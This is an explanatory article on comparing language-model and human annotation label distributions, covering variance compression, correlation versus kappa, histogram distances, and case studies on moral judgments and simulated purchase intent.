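# Comparing the label distributions of language models and human annotators: why matching averages and correlations is not enough

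## Label distributions and what averages and correlations leave out

Annotation means labelling or rating items according to written instructions. For example, a political scientist marks which speeches mention taxes, a teacher scores essays from 1 to 6, or a moderator rates how offensive a comment is. The labels then become data for a study or for training a program to label more items. People did nearly all of this work until recently. Since the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers and companies have given a growing share of it to large language models (LLMs), programs such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude that produce text in reply to instructions. An LLM annotator receives an item and the rules for labelling it, and returns a label or a number.

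Whether a language model's labels can replace human ones depends on what counts as a match. A model may match the human average and rank items much as people do, yet give half the items the same score or never give the top score. The statistics that researchers usually report (an average, a correlation, a coefficient of agreement) can still look excellent because of how they are calculated.

Researchers have turned to model labels mainly to save money and time. *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators* (Pavlovic and Poesio, 2024) reviews twelve studies, several of which report large savings. One found model labels about thirty times more cost-effective than those of crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Another cut labelling costs by 50% to 96% with no loss of performance in the smaller models trained on the labels, and a third cut the time for labelling medical text by 58%.

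The same thing has happened in research on text generation, where someone has to judge the quality of a summary or a chatbot's reply. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers from four conferences. Fewer than 1% used an LLM as judge before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. The share using human judges fell from 51% to 43% over the six years.

### How researchers check model labels

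Yang and colleagues found that only 254 (37%) of 679 papers that used LLM judges compared the judge with people. Where they could examine the comparisons by criterion, the typical correlation was fairly high for overall quality but about 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence.

Models can do well in careful comparisons with human coders. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took yes/no labelling tasks from 14 political science articles and drew 100 texts for each. All three labelled the texts themselves, without discussing hard cases with one another, and had 13 LLMs label them using the same codebooks (the written rules for applying the labels). They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of the disagreement observed within texts to the disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels. Alpha is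 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

On the seven tasks where people agreed better, the three coders' agreement with one another averaged 0.61, and every model but the oldest had an agreement of between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the coders' agreement was only 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them was 0.29 to 0.44. The models also disagreed with one another most on the texts that people disagreed about. When the three coders rewrote one vague codebook, their agreement on that task rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. A difference between a model's label and a person's may therefore come from the text or the rules, so any agreement figure for a model needs to be compared with how well people agree with one another on the same items.

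Yes/no labels are easier to match, though, because the share of yeses determines the whole histogram. Histograms on a five-point or hundred-point scale can differ in many more ways. Even for yes/no labels, the mix of labels affects the agreement figure. In four of the 14 studies, fewer than 14% of labels were yes, and the coders agreed on over 85% of texts while alpha stayed below 0.45.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, gathered 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. They recorded one index per study, preferring quadratic-weighted kappa, a coefficient of agreement that penalises a miss of two points four times as heavily as a miss of one. They found it in 38 studies. For 22 others they recorded a Pearson or Spearman correlation, and for the remaining five another index, such as the root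 mean square error. The kappas ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 and the correlations from 0.05 to 0.91, and some studies published only their best result. Li and colleagues warn that correlations measure association and can be high where absolute agreement is low. None of the indices they list describes how the scores spread over the scale.

### Pooled and per-item distributions

"Label distribution" can mean two things. A pooled distribution is the histogram of all the labels that a rater or group gave across a set of items, and it shows how they use the scale. A per-item distribution is the spread of labels that different raters gave to a single item, and it shows how much they disagree about it.

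Suppose five teachers at each of two schools score ten essays from 1 to 5. At the first school, all five teachers agree on every essay, and each score goes to two essays. At the second, every essay gets one 1, one 2, one 3, one 4 and one 5. Pooling the scores gives the same flat histogram for both schools, with ten of each score, despite the difference in agreement.

Annotators often disagree about single items. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) uses texts that three to five people each labeled using 28 emotion categories, and treats the share of people who chose each category as the text's label distribution. All annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the texts, and no two annotators shared any label for 6.3%.

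To get a distribution of labels from a model that gives one answer per item, researchers can ask the same question many times, poll several models, or ask a model directly how opinion would divide. Pavlovic and Poesio took the last approach with GPT-3.5 on four datasets of offensive, abusive or sexist language. Its answers were heavily concentrated on 80/20 and 20/80 splits. In one dataset, of conversations between users and chatbots, the human annotators were unanimous on 86% of the items, so an 80/20 guess was wrong for most of them.

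Many studies average the human ratings of each item before comparing them with a model's ratings. If half the raters give an item 1 and half give it 5, the average is 3, a rating that nobody gave. Averaging therefore narrows the distribution of human ratings, so a model's ratings can look too clustered near the middle of the scale when compared with individual ratings, but about right when compared with averages.

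### Ten items, three models

In an invented example of how the usual statistics work, people and three models rate the same ten items from 1 to 5. The items come in pairs with equal ratings.

| Items | Human | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 and 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 and 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 and 10 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

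The human ratings are spread evenly across the scale. Model A's ratings cluster near the middle, over a narrower range than the human ratings of the same items, which is called variance compression. Most of Model B's ratings are at the two ends of the scale. Model C rates eight of the ten items 3 or 4 and the other two 1. The mean is 3 in all four columns, so comparing only averages would not reveal any of these differences.

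| | Human | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Variance | 2.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Skew | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.91 |
| Kurtosis | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Bimodality coefficient | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Share rated 5 | 20% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

The variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean, and the standard deviation (SD) is its square root. Model A's variance is a fifth of the human one. Skew and kurtosis are both calculated from standardised ratings, which are the ratings minus their mean, divided by the SD. Skew is the average of their cubes. It is zero for a symmetric histogram, though a lopsided one can also have zero skew, and negative when the longer tail is on the low side, as with Model C.

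Kurtosis is the average of the fourth powers of the standardized ratings, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argued that its only clear meaning concerns the tails, or how much of the distribution lies far from the mean relative to the SD. He argued that it carries almost no information about the peak, although textbooks and websites have long described it as "peakedness". Kurtosis also leaves much of a distribution's shape undetermined. Models A and C both have a kurtosis of 2.5, but A is a symmetric hump and C is lopsided. Four of Model A's ratings lie only one point from the mean, but they count as far out because its SD is 0.63. Model B has eight ratings two points from the mean, but its kurtosis is only 1.25 because that distance is ordinary for its SD of 1.79.

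Estimates of kurtosis from real samples are also unreliable. Vidmar and Vratanar (2025), in *Severe problems with kurtosis*, drew 100,000 samples at each of three sizes (30, 100 and 1,000 values) from five known distributions. For the lognormal, which is strongly skewed, most samples of 1,000 still gave pairs of skew and kurtosis far from the true values. Rating scales have fixed ends, which rules out outliers that extreme, but a kurtosis estimated from a few dozen ratings is still unreliable. A triangular distribution, another of the five, also has fixed ends, and about 15% of its samples of 30 gave estimates above the normal curve's value, although its true kurtosis is well below that.

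The bimodality coefficient combines skew and kurtosis to flag histograms with two separate peaks. In its simple form, it is (skew² + 1) divided by kurtosis. Vidmar and Vratanar note that kurtosis can never be smaller than skew² + 1, so the coefficient is the lowest kurtosis possible at that skew divided by the actual kurtosis. It reaches 1 when every label falls on one of two values. The usual benchmark is 5/9 (about 0.556), the value for a flat continuous distribution, and higher values suggest two peaks.

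### Correlation and kappa

Pearson's correlation, r, is the average product of the two raters' standardised ratings, so it ignores differences in their means and SDs. If a model adds one point to every rating, subtracting the mean removes the point. If a model halves every rating's distance from its mean, its SD halves too, and dividing by the SD cancels the change. A model that answered 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 wherever people answered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would have a correlation of exactly 1 with them, yet it would never rate anything below 2 or above 4. *The Many-to-Many Mapping* (Pandit and Schuller, 2019) describes r as capturing the precision of a linear relationship but not its accuracy.

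Spearman's correlation replaces each rating with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. Any change that keeps the order keeps the ranks, so more kinds of change leave Spearman's correlation unaffected than Pearson's. If a model turned the five human ratings into 90, 91, 92, 93 and 99 on a hundred-point scale, Spearman's correlation would still be exactly 1.

Some researchers prefer a measure that ignores absolute scores. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 LLMs rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with those of trained experts and with how much the pupils went on to learn. They used Kendall's tau, which is based on how often two raters put a pair of lessons in the same order, because they regarded absolute scores as vulnerable to noise and to differences in how raters use the scale. Rank agreement is a reasonable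 measure of whether a model can tell which lesson was better, but it is not enough when the ratings are used as quantities, for instance to estimate what share of items deserves a 5. Such an estimate needs to be corrected using a small random sample that people have also labelled, a procedure called rectification.

Quadratic-weighted kappa is stricter. Its standard definition has several steps. Count how often each combination of ratings occurs, say a 2 from the person and a 3 from the model. Work out how often each combination would occur if the two raters' labels had nothing to do with each other but each kept their own histogram. Weight every combination by the squared gap between the ratings, add up both sets of counts, and subtract the ratio of observed to expected from one. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, showed that all this bookkeeping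 reduces to a short formula. Written with means and variances, it is:

kappa = 1 − (mean squared error) / (human variance + model variance + (difference of means)²)

Here the mean squared error is the average squared difference between the two ratings of an item. This formula for kappa is algebraically the same as the concordance correlation coefficient that Pandit and Schuller study. That coefficient equals Pearson's r times a factor of at most 1, which shrinks as the two means or the two SDs move apart. Kappa therefore never exceeds a positive r, and a gap between them is a rough sign that the means or SDs differ.

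| Compared with the human ratings | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Mean squared error | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| … part from unequal SDs | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| … part from imperfect correlation | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

All three models correlate extremely well with people. None of them puts two items in the opposite order to people; at worst they give equal ratings to items that people rated differently. Kappa is lower for Model A, at 0.67, which is just below the 0.70 that Li and colleagues cite as the preferred value for automated essay scoring. Models B and C are well above 0.70, although Model B gives twice as many 5s as people do and Model C gives none. *Functional Correlations in the Pursuit of Performance Assessment of Classifiers*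 (2019) points out that weighted kappa condenses the data into one number and loses information whatever weights one picks.

### Where the error sits

The last rows of the table come from an identity that separates what a check of averages covers from what a correlation covers:

mean squared error = (difference of means)² + (difference of SDs)² + 2 × (human SD) × (model SD) × (1 − r)

The identity takes two lines to derive. Pandit and Schuller start their main theorem from the fact that the two variances plus the squared difference of means equal the mean squared error plus twice the covariance. Writing the covariance as r times the product of the two SDs, moving that term to the other side, and completing the square on the SDs gives the identity.

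Comparing averages reflects the difference of means, and a correlation reflects the final term, but neither shows the difference of SDs. Model A's SD is 0.63, while the human SD is 1.41, and this gap accounts for 0.61 of the model's total error of 0.80. Reporting only the equal means and the correlation of 0.89 would therefore leave out about three quarters of Model A's error.

Compression is not always a mistake, however. If the means are equal and the correlation r is fixed, squared error is smallest when the model's SD is r times the human SD. A rater who is unsure and wants small squared errors should hedge towards the middle, and a model fitted to human ratings by least squares will do so. Vaughn and Justice showed that, for linear models, the least-squares predictions have the human spread multiplied by the correlation, and the predictions that maximise kappa are the same predictions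 stretched to the full human spread. The choice of target therefore changes the histogram but not the correlation. In the ten-item example, the error-minimising SD for a correlation of 0.89 would be about 1.26, twice Model A's, so such hedging does not explain a spread as narrow as Model A's.

The identity is also limited because it contains only means, SDs and r. Models B and C have the same total error, 0.40, but quite different histograms. Model B still gets the higher kappa, because its wide spread raises its covariance with the human ratings. Pandit and Schuller prove more generally that the same mean squared error is compatible with a range of concordance values, and that a smaller error can go with worse concordance.

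### Distances between histograms

To compare whole histograms researchers use distances. Four turn up often.

- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance works on cumulative shares: what fraction of ratings is 1 or lower, 2 or lower, and so on. It is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves.
- Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences between the two shares of each label and halves the sum. It runs from 0 for identical histograms to 1 for histograms with no overlap.
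- Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that labels must travel along the scale to turn one histogram into the other.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the two histograms and measures, with logarithms of the ratios of shares, how far each lies from that average. With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 to 1. Ratings on a continuous scale first need sorting into bins, and the result depends on the bins.

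Total variation and Jensen-Shannon do not depend on the order of the labels. That suits emotions or topics, but it is a drawback on a rating scale, where giving a 1 instead of a 2 is a smaller error than giving a 1 instead of a 5. KS and Wasserstein use the order.

*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares the split of human votes with the split of three models' votes on each text that has at least three human labels. The average total variation distance from the human split was 0.49 for the three models pooled, 0.57 to 0.59 for each model alone, and 0.75 for random labels. Pooling the models brought the spread of labels closer to the human spread, but a large gap remained.

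A pooled distance depends only on the histograms, not on which item got which label. If the ten human ratings are shuffled among the items at random, all four distances between the shuffled and original ratings are zero, while the correlation between them is zero on average. Distances can therefore supplement a correlation but cannot replace it.

All three models have a KS distance of 0.2 and a total variation distance of 0.4 from the human ratings, although Model A squeezes the scale, Model B splits into two camps and Model C leans to one side. Wasserstein distance separates Model A, at 0.8, from the other two, at 0.4, because eight of Model A's ten labels are one step from where the human histogram would have them. It does not separate B from C, because each differs from the human histogram by four labels moved one step. For Model B, two 2s move to 1 and two 4s move to 5. For Model C, two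 2s move to 3 and two 5s move to 4. Jensen-Shannon divergence does not separate B from C either, at 0.25 for both and 0.28 for Model A.

The size of a distance does not show which way the labels moved, and for many uses the direction matters most. A company that acts on every item rated 5 would act on two items using human ratings, four using Model B's, and none using Model A's or Model C's.

Summary statistics for shape, such as the bimodality coefficient, can also mislead. Model C scores 0.73, well above the 0.556 benchmark and not far below Model B's 0.80, but it passes the benchmark only because of its skew. With zero skew and the same kurtosis of 2.5, it would score 0.40, the same as Model A. The coefficient can't show whether Model C's two items at 1 form a second peak or a thin tail. The flat human histogram has no peaks, yet it also passes the benchmark, with a score of 0.59. This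 is because the benchmark is the coefficient of a continuous flat distribution, which has a kurtosis of 1.8, while five equally full steps have a kurtosis of 1.7.

Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) show the same weakness in *Good things peak in pairs*, using samples of 100 values. A skewed histogram that clearly has only one peak passes the benchmark and scores higher than a similar histogram with a real second peak.

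Pfister and colleagues also give a version of the formula that corrects for sample size, which changes the values a great deal when there are only ten items. The corrected coefficient is 0.33 for the human ratings, 0.23 for Model A, 0.45 for Model B and 0.49 for Model C. None of them now passes the benchmark, and Model C ranks as more two-peaked than Model B, even though Model B has four ratings at each end of the scale. With hundreds of ratings, the two versions give nearly the same values. Pfister and colleagues recommend using the coefficient together with Hartigan's dip test, which tests for departures from a single peak. Where the two conflict, they advise checking skew and kurtosis separately and looking at the histogram.

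## Moral judgments: high correlation, few distinct ratings

Psychologists often ask people to rate how right or wrong an act is, so moral ratings were an early test of whether a language model could stand in for a sample of people. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues ran such a test in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023). Their scenarios came from five published papers and included shouting at a waiter, stealing a parking space and rescuing a person from an oncoming car. They gave 16 scenarios to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) as examples and had it rate the other 464 on a scale from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). The correlation between its ratings and the average human ratings was 0.95. In the one dataset that they split by gender and age, it was above 0.93 for every group.

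They called the result "just one anecdote" and expected models to supplement human participants rather than replace them. They suggested using models to try out hypotheses and pilot questions, but warned that a model can act as only a single participant, because it tends to collapse many people's judgments into one opinion.

Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) reported that the model's responses "correlated 95%" with human ones, a figure easily misread as agreement on 95% of the scenarios. It also quoted a co-author, Kurt Gray, who had at first thought that experiments would be off limits. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) says readers took the result as a sign that models had strong potential to replace participants, at least in structured, scenario-based tasks. *AI language models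 cannot replace human research participants* (Long and Laskowski, 2024) replied that human subjects are indispensable in several ways.

### Nine values against 57

Matthew Grizzard, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, and his colleagues examined more than the correlation in a 2025 article in *Scientific Reports*. According to the university's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The researchers compared the average ratings with predictions from text-davinci-003, the model Dillion and colleagues had used, and from the newer GPT-4o.

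Both models' predictions correlated highly with the human ratings, but showed clear, meaningful gaps from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. They also used few distinct ratings. One model used nine across all 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Because of this clumping, situations that people saw as very different received identical scores.

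The correlation did not reveal the clumping because a rater can correlate highly with human averages while using only a few distinct scores. Suppose that human averages are spread evenly over the scale, and that a rater only sorts acts into k equally wide classes and gives every act in a class the same middle score. The correlation between the two is then the square root of 1 − 1/k², which is 0.94 for three classes (bad, neutral and good) and 0.994 for nine. When scenarios range from cruelty to rescue, any rater that can tell the broad classes apart will therefore have a high correlation.

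The count of 57 is weak evidence that individual people make fine distinctions, because averaging over many raters produces many distinct values. If 100 people each give a whole number from −4 to 4, their average is a multiple of 0.01 and can take 801 values. If 60 averages landed on those values at random, about 58 would be distinct, however crudely each person had used the scale. One person answering in whole numbers on the same scale can give at most nine distinct ratings. A model that gives 16 on such a scale therefore has no shortfall compared with one person, and it must be answering in fractions.

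Clumping still matters if researchers use the model's numbers in place of the human averages, because they cannot rank or match situations that share a score. But the loss of precision is small, since rounding to the nearest whole number moves a score by a quarter of a point on average. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, found nearly the same gap, 0.23 points, between the scenario averages of two random halves of their human sample.

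### One model against one person

The same 2026 study also allows a comparison of errors. A sample of 727 people, representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, rated 144 scenarios. Half came from the 2023 set, and half were new versions that changed the meaning, such as by altering the harm or intention. The SD of people's ratings of a scenario averaged 1.32 for the original scenarios and 1.37 for the new ones. The expected squared error of one randomly chosen person, measured against the scenario's average, is the variance of the ratings. Averaged over scenarios, this variance is at least the square of the average SD.

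| Rater | Correlation, original | Mean squared error, original | Correlation, new | Mean squared error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 1.56 | 0.89 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 1.32 | 0.94 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| One random person | – | at least 1.74 | – | at least 1.88 |

GPT-3.5 misses the human average by about as much as one randomly chosen person would, and the other three models miss it by less. But psychologists rarely rely on one person. Different people's errors partly cancel when averaged, so with an SD of 1.3, the average of 100 people has a standard error of 0.13. Averaging many answers from one model does not have the same effect, because the answers are similar and share the same bias.

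Dillion and colleagues tested this by asking each model to rate each scenario 500 times at temperature 1.0 (the randomness setting). The total variation distance between these answers and the human ratings averaged 0.54 to 0.65, depending on the model. The distance fell to between 0.30 and 0.37 when the researchers asked the model to estimate the mean and SD of people's ratings and built a bell curve from those. GPT-5's lowest distance, 0.27, came from asking it what share of people would choose each rating. Models evidently hold more information about disagreement than their repeated answers contain, but at a distance of 0.27, over a quarter of the ratings would still have to change to match the human distribution.

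The high correlations could also be partly due to memorization, since the original scenarios had appeared in print. Dillion and colleagues had checked for this in 2023, and their new scenarios still gave correlations of 0.89 to 0.95. Schröder and colleagues had reported much poorer agreement on 30 scenarios they reworded. But some of these made little sense ("Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten"), and people rated them as more confusing and disagreed more about them. After the 2026 study adjusted for confusion and disagreement, the models' extra error on the reworded items fell from 1.08 points to 0.44, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

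### Ratings that are too extreme

The models also rated good acts too well and bad acts too harshly. Comparing one model with one person does not explain this. The ratings of randomly chosen people average out to the group's mean, so a single rater should not be systematically more extreme than the group.

Part of the cause may be that disagreement among people pulls their average away from the ends of the scale. Suppose 70% of people rate an act −4, 20% rate it −3 and 10% rate it −1. The average is −3.5, but the most common rating is −4. A model that gives the most common rating will seem harsher than the average on bad acts and more generous on good ones. This would not explain why the models also rated neutral acts better than people did.

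It is unclear whether newer models still do this. Dillion and colleagues found no detectable lean towards higher or lower ratings in GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 or Qwen3-32B. However, their test averages the signed differences over all scenarios, so ratings that are too high for good acts and too low for bad ones would cancel out.

The error figures suggest that some of the problem remains. On the original scenarios, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B have the same correlation of 0.97, but GPT-4o-mini's squared error is two and a half times as large. The gap between its average and the human one accounts for only about 0.04 of its error of 1.32. Squared error depends only on the means, SDs and correlation, so most of GPT-4o-mini's excess error must come from a spread unlike the human one. The error figures don't show whether that spread is too wide or too narrow, but Grizzard's results suggest it is too wide.

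### The most probable number and the weighted average

A likely source of the repeated values is how a language model produces a number. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), but at temperature zero it returns only the most probable one, so much of what it computed never reaches the researcher.

Suppose a model rates one word 3 with 60% probability, 4 with 35% and 2 with 5%, and another word 3 with 55%, 2 with 40% and 4 with 5%. It answers 3 both times, but the average rating weighted by probability is 3.30 for the first word and 2.65 for the second. G-Eval, a 2023 method for scoring generated text, used this weighting.

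*Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) had eight models rate English words on 13 features, such as how concrete a word is or how far people experience it by taste. The researchers computed both the most probable rating and the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, but reported results only for the weighted average because it generally matched human ratings better. Rounding the weighted averages and the human averages to whole numbers usually made little difference to the correlations, as the arithmetic of grouping scores into classes would predict. Researchers who choose between whole-number scores and finer ones by correlation alone may therefore see little reason to prefer the finer ones.

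Larger gains have come from fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on examples of the task. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) describes the most probable answer and the weighted average as the two usual ways to produce word ratings. In its case study of word familiarity, fine-tuning raised Spearman's correlation with human ratings from 0.8 to 0.9.

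Weighting yields more distinct values but does not correct their spread. In the study of 13 features, people rated "bicycle" 6.81 for concreteness and "bid" 3.42. The weighted scores of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, were 4.73 and 4.50, which nearly erases the difference. GPT-4o's scores were 7 and 2.96, which exaggerates the difference. Weighting also requires access to the model's probabilities, which some providers do not offer. Researchers can instead ask for a written answer and convert the text into a rating, as in work on purchase intent.

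### Scale length and numbering

The scale affects where the scores cluster. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five current models score 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. Each of their 16 scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed either whole numbers only or any number in the range, and either was centred on zero or had no negative numbers. To compare the scales, they converted every score to a range from 0 to 1.

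Model scores concentrated on particular values, such as the midpoint and whole numbers. For political leaning, the models placed 44% to 67% of the sentences in the middle third of the scale, depending on its design, compared with 19% for the human labels. The human labels are a poor basis for comparison because they describe the news outlet rather than the sentence. The instructions also told the models to use the midpoint whenever the evidence was absent, mixed or unclear, which explains some of the concentration there. For film reviews, by contrast, most scores fell in the top or bottom third. This two-peaked distribution also occurs in model scores of academic papers.

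Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by 0.085 to 0.098 on average and put 18% to 20% of texts into a different third. Rounding explains little of this on long scales. On a 21-point scale, rounding to the nearest whole number would move an evenly spread score by about 0.013, but switching between allowing only whole numbers and allowing any number moved scores by 0.078. Some of the movement may be variation between runs, since three of the models ran at temperature 1.0. Detailed scoring criteria made almost no difference, and more reasoning before the answer reduced the movement only slightly.

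Toxicity ratings were the most sensitive to the scale. On scales that allowed any number, models put 47% to 52% of comments in the top third when the scale was centred on zero, and 12% to 22% when it had no negative numbers. The models seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic" even where the scale's lowest point was −5 or −10. Numbering affects people's ratings too. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment in which respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when its labels ran from −5 to 5 than when they ran from 0 to 10. A model's ratings are therefore best compared with ratings that people gave on the same scale.

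In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six models rate 150 items from six test sets on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. They measured agreement between the average student rating and the average model rating with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's correlation, falls when the two sets of ratings have different means or spreads. The intraclass correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

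They conclude that the 0–5 scale works best. But its lead over 0–100 is only 0.013, and 0–100 sometimes came out ahead when they reran two of the models at other temperatures. The evidence against 0–10 is a little stronger, although that scale gave the best agreement on one test set, which contained open-ended answers to questions.

For the 25 moral items, agreement was 0.891 on the 0–5 scale, 0.843 on 0–10 and 0.857 on 0–100. Each model's moral ratings also changed little between scales, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.958, compared with 0.740 for the open-ended answers. Averaging six models hides some of each model's clumping and error, just as averaging people's ratings does. Over all 150 items, the best single model, GPT-4o, reached 0.816 on the 0–5 scale, and the weakest, Mistral-7B, reached 0.596.

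## Purchase intent: ranking and histogram come apart

The moral scenarios ranged from cruelty to rescue, so a rater who could only tell the broad classes apart still correlated highly with people. But people like most product ideas about equally, so it is hard for a model to rank the ideas correctly and easy for it to match how people use the scale.

Before a company launches a product, it usually shows a description to a few hundred consumers and asks how likely they are to buy it, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Marketers call the answer purchase intent. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) tested whether consumers simulated by language models could give similar answers. They used 57 such surveys of ideas for personal care products, with 150 to 400 participants each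 and 9,300 in all. The surveys' mean ratings averaged 4.0, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 according to the main text, or 0.2 according to the appendix.

For each participant, the researchers told GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer as a person with the same age, gender, income and other known details, and showed the model an image describing the product.

Seven of the nine researchers work at PyMC Labs, a statistics consultancy, and two at Colgate-Palmolive, which makes personal care products. PyMC Labs has since given a talk promoting a "Synthetic Consumers Platform" that builds on the study. The talk's announcement advertised "up to 90% accuracy", but the 90% in the study is a ratio of two correlations, not a share of correct answers.

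### The ceiling for the correlation

The products differ so little that even two groups of people would not rank them identically. To estimate how well two groups would agree, Maier and colleagues split each survey's participants into random halves, averaged each half's ratings of the product, and correlated the two sets of 57 averages. They used the mean correlation over 2,000 splits as a ceiling. Correlation attainment is the model's correlation with one human half divided by this ceiling. GPT-4o's best method had a correlation of 0.72 and an attainment of 90%, which implies a ceiling of about 0.8.

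A model could in principle exceed this ceiling, because both human halves contain sampling noise and a model that gave every product its true average would add none. With a ceiling of 0.8, such a model would correlate at about 0.89 (the square root of 0.8) with one human half, an attainment of 112%. An attainment of 90% therefore means the model predicts one half of the panel slightly less well than the other half does.

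The ceiling also suggests that 0.2 is the right figure for the SD of the human averages. Surveys had 163 participants on average, so if individual answers have an SD of about one point, sampling noise alone gives the averages an SD of 0.08. If their total SD were only 0.1, the averages from two halves of each panel would correlate at far less than 0.8.

The second measure, KS similarity, is one minus the KS distance between the human and simulated histograms for a product. Maier and colleagues averaged it over the 57 surveys.

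### Asking for a number

When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a single number from 1 to 5, it reached 82% attainment but a KS similarity of only 0.26. It mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, whereas people mostly answered 4 or 5. If a model answered 3 every time, its KS similarity to this kind of panel would equal the share of people who answered 3 or lower. A value of 0.26 therefore suggests that about three quarters of people answered 4 or 5.

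Answers this uniform can still rank products well, because the few that differ can track how popular each product is. Suppose 200 simulated consumers all answer 3, except that 20 answer 4 for the most popular product and 20 answer 2 for the least popular. The product averages then range only from 2.9 to 3.1, but correlation doesn't depend on the width of that range. GPT-4o's averages had a mean of 2.96 and an SD of 0.11.

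Maier and colleagues also tried instructions that encouraged the models to use the top of the scale. The histograms became slightly more like the human ones, but the ranking got worse.

### From sentences to ratings

Their main proposal, semantic similarity rating (SSR), lets the model answer in words and turns the words into ratings afterwards:

1. The model, in its role as a consumer, writes a short reply to the question of how likely it is to buy the product.
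2. A second program, an OpenAI embedding model, turns the reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The researchers compare the reply's embedding with those of five anchor statements that they wrote in advance, one for each point on the scale. The measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows.
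4. They subtract the lowest of the five similarities from all five, then divide each result by their total. This gives a probability for each rating, with zero for the least similar.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 with six sets of anchors and average the probabilities. Averaging over all the simulated consumers then gives the product's histogram.

Suppose the similarities to the anchors for 1 to 5 are 0.30, 0.34, 0.40, 0.48 and 0.42. Subtracting the smallest, 0.30, leaves 0, 0.04, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.12. Dividing these by their sum, 0.44, gives probabilities of 0%, 9%, 23%, 41% and 27%. Without the subtraction, the probabilities would range only from 15% to 25%. Maier and colleagues make this subtraction because embeddings of "very likely" and "very unlikely" statements are so close together that the histogram would otherwise be almost flat.

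They also tested a simpler method, follow-up rating, in which the same model reads the written reply and converts it into one whole number. The table gives results for the product images, with SSR results averaged over all six anchor sets.

| Method | Demographic details | Correlation attainment | KS similarity | Mean (SD) of product averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct number | yes | 82% | 0.26 | 2.96 (0.11) |
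| GPT-4o, follow-up rating | yes | 85% | 0.72 | 3.67 (0.55) |
| GPT-4o, SSR | yes | 90% | 0.88 | 3.77 (0.31) |
| Gemini, direct number | yes | 80% | 0.39 | 3.17 (0.40) |
| Gemini, follow-up rating | yes | 92% | 0.59 | 3.33 (0.75) |
| Gemini, SSR | yes | 91% | 0.80 | 3.51 (0.42) |
| Gemini, follow-up rating | no | 64% | 0.67 | 4.25 (0.34) |
| Gemini, SSR | no | 16% | 0.91 | 3.94 (0.08) |

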